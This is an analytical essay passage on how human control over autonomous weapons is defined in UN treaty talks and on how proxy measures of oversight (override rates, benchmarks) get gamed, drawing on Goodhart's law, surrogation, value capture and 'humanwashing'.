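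Whether a weapon falls under the rules can also depend on how people describe its target. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the adoption that the definition covers a weapon if people give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. He distinguished this from giving it a specific group that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. By implication, the rules might cover a weapon sent to attack "the tanks in this valley" but not one sent to attack "that column of tanks".

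### One phrase, several readings

States that accepted the text do not agree on what it requires. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law but wants to leave the forms and methods of control to each state, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. At the same meeting, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

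Türkiye is right that a set of elements can't create law by itself, but its reading of the phrase is harder to reconcile with the drafting history. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that in den Bosch had moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The move would have been unnecessary if the phrase added nothing. Türkiye's second point is still reasonable, because someone who sets tight limits with full knowledge of a weapon may have more control than someone who watches a screen and approves each strike.

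The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. It submitted a working paper on the critical elements of such rules days before the September session (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots also wants binding rules, and Human Rights Watch would extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people. These groups see the retreat from stronger wording as part of the problem. A September side event had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

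*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the paper on military robots, would instead replace "control" with "command". It takes control to require direct oversight, which hardly fits a weapon nobody can watch. An officer can command soldiers she can't see by giving them a purpose and limits and answering for the result. Her order would naturally include limits on time, area and targets, and an inspector would examine the order and check whether the weapon kept to it. But commanders also rely on soldiers to notice when an order no longer makes sense. A soldier who found a food lorry where he expected a missile launcher would probably hold his fire, while the weapon in the example would keep to its order and destroy the lorry.

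### What vagueness bought and what it costs

In November 2026 the treaty's members had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Most governments wanted to negotiate a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Because the conference decides by consensus, neither could be outvoted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, reports that by half past three in the morning on the last night, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

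The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

Vague wording probably helped the group adopt its report. Türkiye and Austria could both accept a phrase about human judgement because each could read it in its own way, whereas a two-hour maximum would have left them less room to differ. However, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations objected to one paragraph because its terms had no shared interpretation. The agreed text also didn't lead to a mandate for binding rules in November, when the dispute was about legal force, which vague wording about control couldn't obscure.

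Without an agreed figure for duration, it is hard for one state to show that another has broken the rules. If a weapon roams over a border region for a week, its owner can say that a week was appropriate to the context. Outsiders would also struggle to establish how long the weapon was there. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but a limit on duration may be a software setting that an officer can change in seconds. Under the December draft, states would exchange their practices on legal reviews of weapons only voluntarily. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

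The experts could make the limits checkable without agreeing on one figure for every war. Before each mission, they could require the responsible officer to record the area, the hours, the maximum number of engagements, the permitted targets and the error rate she expects. Armed forces would not publish these records during a war, but they could seal them and give them to investigators after an incident. The commander with the lorries would have recorded an expected error rate of 2%. Investigators could then ask where that figure came from and who knew that the testers had switched the cooling off.

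## How measuring what is easy displaces what matters

An office can report its override rate more easily than the attention behind it, just as a government can report a weapon's time limit more easily than a commander's understanding. When people rely on such figures, four different things can go wrong:

- They choose a proxy *because the data exist*, and leave out whatever has no data.
- They *reward the proxy*, and it stops indicating the goal.
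- They *mistake the proxy for the goal*, and pursue it even when nobody rewards them for it.
- They *display the figure* to outsiders as proof of compliance, whatever lies behind it.

### Choosing the figure that already exists

A relative of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen toured Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) points out that the device counts steps because manufacturers know how to make a watch that does that, but not one that tracks "spiritual renewal" or the pleasure of paddling a canoe across a quiet lake.

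Offices that measure oversight by whatever their software already logs are choosing figures because they are easy to collect. Even if nobody cheats, the result is what Messick called construct underrepresentation, in which a measure leaves out important parts of the concept it is meant to capture.

People can then neglect whatever the measure leaves out. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, according to Branford and Kraft. Collecting data from other languages and regions costs money but does not raise a developer's score on a benchmark that omits them. If auditors of a benefits office sample only online applications because those are easiest to retrieve, its managers have little reason to train anyone to review paper ones.

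### An override quota

A hypothetical agency uses software that is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 recommendations, and its reviewers approve everything. The agency works out that good reviewers would override about 5%, so it requires every reviewer to override 5%.

Perfect reviewers would indeed override 5%, but so would someone who picked 50 files at random. She would correct about 2.5 errors (5% of 50) and spoil about 47.5 sound decisions (5% of 950):

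wrong decisions = 50 − 2.5 + 47.5 = 95

The number of wrong decisions nearly doubles, while the indicator on the agency's dashboard turns green. The quota also harms the work of people who were reviewing properly:

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions without the quota | With the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything, but overrides 50 at random to meet the quota | 50 | 95 |
| Overrides 30, of which 28 rightly, and adds 20 at random to meet the quota | 24 | 43 |
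| Never makes a mistake, and uses improved software with only five errors | 0 | 45 |

The last reviewer can correct five errors, but then has to spoil 45 sound decisions to reach 50 overrides.

Real reviewers would probably look for a less harmful way to comply. If the system counts any edit as an override, they could move a payment date by a day. Applicants would hardly notice, and the agency would learn nothing from the override rate.

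### Why rewarding a measure can ruin it

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Campbell's law* adds that the more a number influences social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

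*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a goal and its proxy can break.

To see the **regressional** variant, suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of her carefulness and her luck. Anyone who picks the highest scorers picks lucky people as well as careful ones. If both quantities vary equally and follow a normal curve, reviewers who score 20 points above average are typically only 10 points above average in carefulness. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. Both claims seem right. The discount corrects the agency's expectations, but it doesn't change the ranking if everyone's score is equally noisy. The agency then still promotes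 some people for their luck.

**Extremal** Goodhart effects arise because a relationship may hold only within the range where people have observed it. Reviewers who spend five minutes on a file may catch more errors than those who spend one, but they wouldn't necessarily catch still more in 40. If an office required 40 minutes, reviewers would mostly leave the file open and walk away from their desks.

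A measure can fail for causal reasons. Suppose reviewers who write long notes also catch more errors, because conscientious people do both. If the agency requires 200 words per case, the notes get longer but nobody becomes more conscientious. Note length then no longer predicts how many errors a reviewer catches, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

In the **adversarial** form, other people have goals of their own and respond to the measure. The standard example is the cobra bounty, which *Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022) recounts as history and Manheim and Garrabrant more cautiously call "supposed". In the story, British officials in colonial India paid for cobra skins, so people bred cobras, then released them when the officials discovered the fraud. The override quota works the same way, because the agency gives its reviewers a reason to produce overrides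 and they do so with as little effort as they can.

A better-documented case comes from Atlanta's public schools, where teachers received bonuses based on their pupils' standardised test scores. According to Markovitz Consulting's *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Metrics*, this gave teachers and principals a reason to erase wrong answers and fill in correct ones. In 2011, state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Besides making the scores useless, the cheating probably hid some pupils' need for extra help.

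Targets don't always do this much damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work and, as its title indicates, adds a benign form.

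Reading time is a risky target by this standard. A reviewer who forgets to close a file on Friday evening logs more than 60 hours by Monday, so the reviewers with the highest reading times would mostly be forgetful ones. If reviewers are instead scored on how many of 50 planted errors they catch, luck or trickery can't raise a score above 50.

### When the measure becomes the goal

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term *surrogation* for managers acting as though a measure were the goal itself, forgetting that the two differ. This differs from gaming, because people who game a measure know that it is not the goal.

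Nguyen's *value capture* is a broader idea. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution offers her a simplified version of them, usually a number, and this version comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it to her own circumstances. Someone who counts steps for a few months and then asks whether she feels any better is not value captured, because she still judges the number by what she cares about.

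Nguyen's main example, drawn from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, he says, students asked what kind of lawyer they wanted to be and looked for a school that suited them. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that had served poor local communities lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

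He also describes a less visible form, *application capture*. A scholar may still say she seeks truth but judge each of her articles by its citations. The head of a benefits office could likewise believe sincerely in human judgement yet settle every staffing question by the override rate.

In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) tested how pay affects such choices. Eighty online workers played the manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose among nine treatments. All nine met the safety standard, but the ones that saved more money produced lower-quality water. Half the workers received a fixed sum of about $5, and the others received 20% of the savings.

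On the scale from 1 to 9, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference. Akinyele interprets the result as surrogation, but participants offered the bonus may have known how their choices affected the water and wanted the money. To tell surrogation from self-interest, a researcher has to remove the reward and see whether the behaviour continues.

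In an experiment described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, Jeremiah Bentley had experienced chess players study chessboards and bet on who would win. They also saw each side's *material count*, which adds up the pieces left on the board but ignores where they stand. A chess program provided a better estimate of who was ahead. In some games one side led because it had more pieces, and in others it led by about as much because its pieces were better placed. A player who bet more on the first kind of game than on the second was relying too much on the count.

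The players first bet for themselves, then for a boss who divided a bonus among four of them, and finally for themselves again. The boss saw the material count and the bets, but not the board or the result of the game. All players wrote a few sentences to explain each bet, but only half of them had a boss who would read the explanations.

Players whose boss saw only numbers shifted their bets towards the material count. They kept this bias in the last round, when they had nobody left to impress and it could only cost them money, which is good evidence of surrogation. Players whose boss read their explanations bet much as they had before.

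Another experiment, *Surrogation*, found that a measure can have this effect just by being present, even when pay doesn't depend on it. So abolishing the override quota might not undo all the damage. A reviewer who has worked under it for two years may still feel that they have done poor work on a day without overrides.

### Humanwashing

A figure can also mislead outsiders without changing anyone's work. For example, the benefits office could truthfully advertise that "a human reviews every decision" even if the human signs them all without reading them.

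In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare claims that there is a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. Companies and commentators make these claims to make a system look as good as possible, without disclosing its possible downsides. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies an incentive to say only that a human was in the loop. Data protection rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions create a similar incentive.

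Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. A token reviewer can therefore leave applicants worse off than having no reviewer. If the office persuades everyone that its reviewer's involvement is meaningful, applicants in the UK lose the safeguards for solely automated decisions and gain nothing in return.

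The word "loop" adds to the confusion. A colleague who keeps you in the loop is giving you information, whereas in an engineer's control loop, instructions go back to the machine. Saying that someone is "in the loop" can therefore make her sound in charge when she only receives reports. Wilson and colleagues argue that deployed decision systems contain no real loop, because nothing returns to where it started. Whether there is a real loop seems less important than whether the reviewer can change the outcome.

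They recommend asking what effect the human has and what the evidence for it is. If the human has no evident effect, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. This test would expose the office's advertisement, but, like Douer and Meyer's measure, it would also fail a careful checker whose software never makes a mistake.

People who make such claims sometimes believe them. Managers, for example, may publish the override rate in good faith because they have come to equate it with oversight.

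### Who decides what counts

Branford and Kraft's critique of AI benchmarks, published in August 2026, is mainly about power. Wealthy companies and elite institutions create the most influential benchmarks, and the companies also build the models that compete on them. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, Branford and Kraft argue that this arrangement contributes to four forms of oppression.

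Under *exploitation*, researchers everywhere work to raise the scores, but the companies that can turn higher scores into products take most of the benefit. *Marginalisation* affects those who can't afford the computing power or who study languages that the main benchmarks omit. *Powerlessness* affects users, who have to take the scores on trust, and researchers, who can publish a benchmark but can't make anyone adopt it. Under *cultural imperialism*, one group's idea of a good answer is treated as a neutral standard.

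Branford and Kraft also give examples of gaming. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the company's team had "fudged" the results for Llama 4 a little by using different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The company that built the benchmark had agreed to keep OpenAI's involvement secret until the model's release, and had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Readers of the score lacked a fact they needed to judge it, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

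"Oppression" seems a strong word for what happens to skilled researchers, and Branford and Kraft acknowledge that such people don't resemble the powerless in Young's account. They also write that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and keep outsiders away. This is an overstatement, since a biased test can still detect real improvement in what it covers.

Their point about who sets the terms is more convincing, and it applies to human control too. Suppose a regulator measures meaningful involvement with the review log that the largest software supplier already produces. Smaller suppliers then have to produce the same log. Applicants who think reading time is irrelevant cannot change the standard, though it determines whether their cases count as properly reviewed.

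### The case for imperfect measures

Some defenders of metrics think critics blame the wrong thing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* compares the critics to people who blame speedometers for drunk driving, and argues that leaders should answer for the metrics they choose.

A stronger argument for measuring human control is that an unmeasured requirement has to compete with measured ones. A manager who has to report the number of cases closed, but nothing about the quality of review, will cut back on review whenever the queue grows, and her superiors won't find out. Measurements also give outsiders evidence. The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna came from the company's own documents, and without it, critics would have had little more than former employees' word.

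People can also correct a bad indicator in public. Anyone who hears about the override quota can do the arithmetic and send it to the agency, but nobody can check a manager's private impression that her staff "use their judgement" in this way. Private impressions also have biases. Before the law school rankings, students learned about schools partly by visiting them and talking to people, which presumably favoured those who could afford to travel and had lawyers in the family.

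This is a good argument for measuring but a weaker one for setting targets. Printing a warning next to a figure is not enough, because public correction also requires someone with authority to listen. When the United Nations began ranking countries by its Human Development Index, the committee responsible published a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Nguyen recounts that governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no reward depended on it.

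On balance, an agency that relies on human review should measure it, even badly, because otherwise it has only the office's own account to rely on. But the agency should not set targets for anything that staff can produce without exercising control, such as overrides, notes or minutes.

### Remedies

Using *several different measures* has some experimental support. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found less surrogation among managers paid on several measures of a strategy than among those paid on one. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler explain in a Harvard Business Review article, reprinted in the NZ Herald, that multiple measures remind people that no single one captures the whole strategy. They acknowledge that using several makes evaluation more complicated.

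The measures also need to be hard to game with the same trick. Reading time, files opened and override rate all come from one log, and a reviewer can raise all three without thinking. A colleague's blind review of the overridden files is harder to game. If the colleague is always right, she will agree with about 5% of the random overrides but 93% of the careful reviewer's (28 of 30).

*Minimum levels* protect groups whose poor results an average can hide. Suppose reviewers catch 36 of 45 errors in ordinary files but only one of five in files with translated documents. They catch 74% overall, yet applicants who rely on translations get almost no protection. Branford and Kraft cite an experiment that found the same problem in benchmarks, where averages obscured weaknesses in areas with few test questions. A minimum of 60% for each group would reveal the failure, but five errors are too few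 for a reliable estimate, so the office would have to plant more errors in translated files. People also tend to stop improving once they reach a minimum, so it should be set at a level the office would accept permanently.

*Planted errors* are harder to game than a quota because reviewers don't know which files contain them. This works only while the planted files stay secret. Developers of coding models have reportedly chosen training examples that closely resemble the questions in a well-known benchmark, SWE-bench, with much the same effect as memorising the answers. An office that reused its planted cases, or let the people who train its reviewers see them, would soon have the same problem.

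*Qualitative review* has good support from Bentley's experiment. All of his players wrote explanations, but these prevented the bias only when the boss would read them. An agency that makes reviewers give reasons but never reads them should expect little benefit. Because reading takes time, a supervisor might read ten at random each month and discuss them with the reviewer.

Changing the goals the office sets for people may also help. According to Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019), David Welsh and colleagues found that 61% of people with an outcome goal inflated their results. Among people with a learning goal, the share was lower but still high, at 44%.

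The evidence for *giving those affected a say* is less direct, because it concerns managers rather than people subject to their decisions. A 2013 study by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped to select a strategy were less prone to surrogation. According to Akinyele, taking part in the deliberation but not the selection did not necessarily help. This suggests that consultation alone may achieve little.

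Branford and Kraft have a similar worry about platforms where the public votes on which AI model gives the better answer. Participants judge on terms someone else set, and companies use their unpaid work to improve commercial products. A benefits agency could do better by letting a panel of applicants and caseworkers strike out an indicator. Ohnesorge's objection that stakeholders' values can interfere with good quantification applies less here, because a panel doesn't need to design a scale to remove a bad indicator.

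Some evidence also supports *retiring indicators* once people have learned to game them. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* reports an experiment in which a flexible system of performance measures reduced surrogation. OpenAI has stopped evaluating its models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and published evidence that leading models had already been exposed to test material.

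An agency that replaces its indicators every year can't tell whether it is improving. It can also drop an indicator because the results are embarrassing and call that a reform. To prevent this, it could announce in advance what would make it retire a measure, and run the old measure alongside its replacement for six months. It could retire the override rate, for example, if the rate rises sharply while reviewers catch hardly any more planted errors. Reviewers who overrode at random would reach the 5% quota within weeks and still miss 19 of every 20 planted errors.
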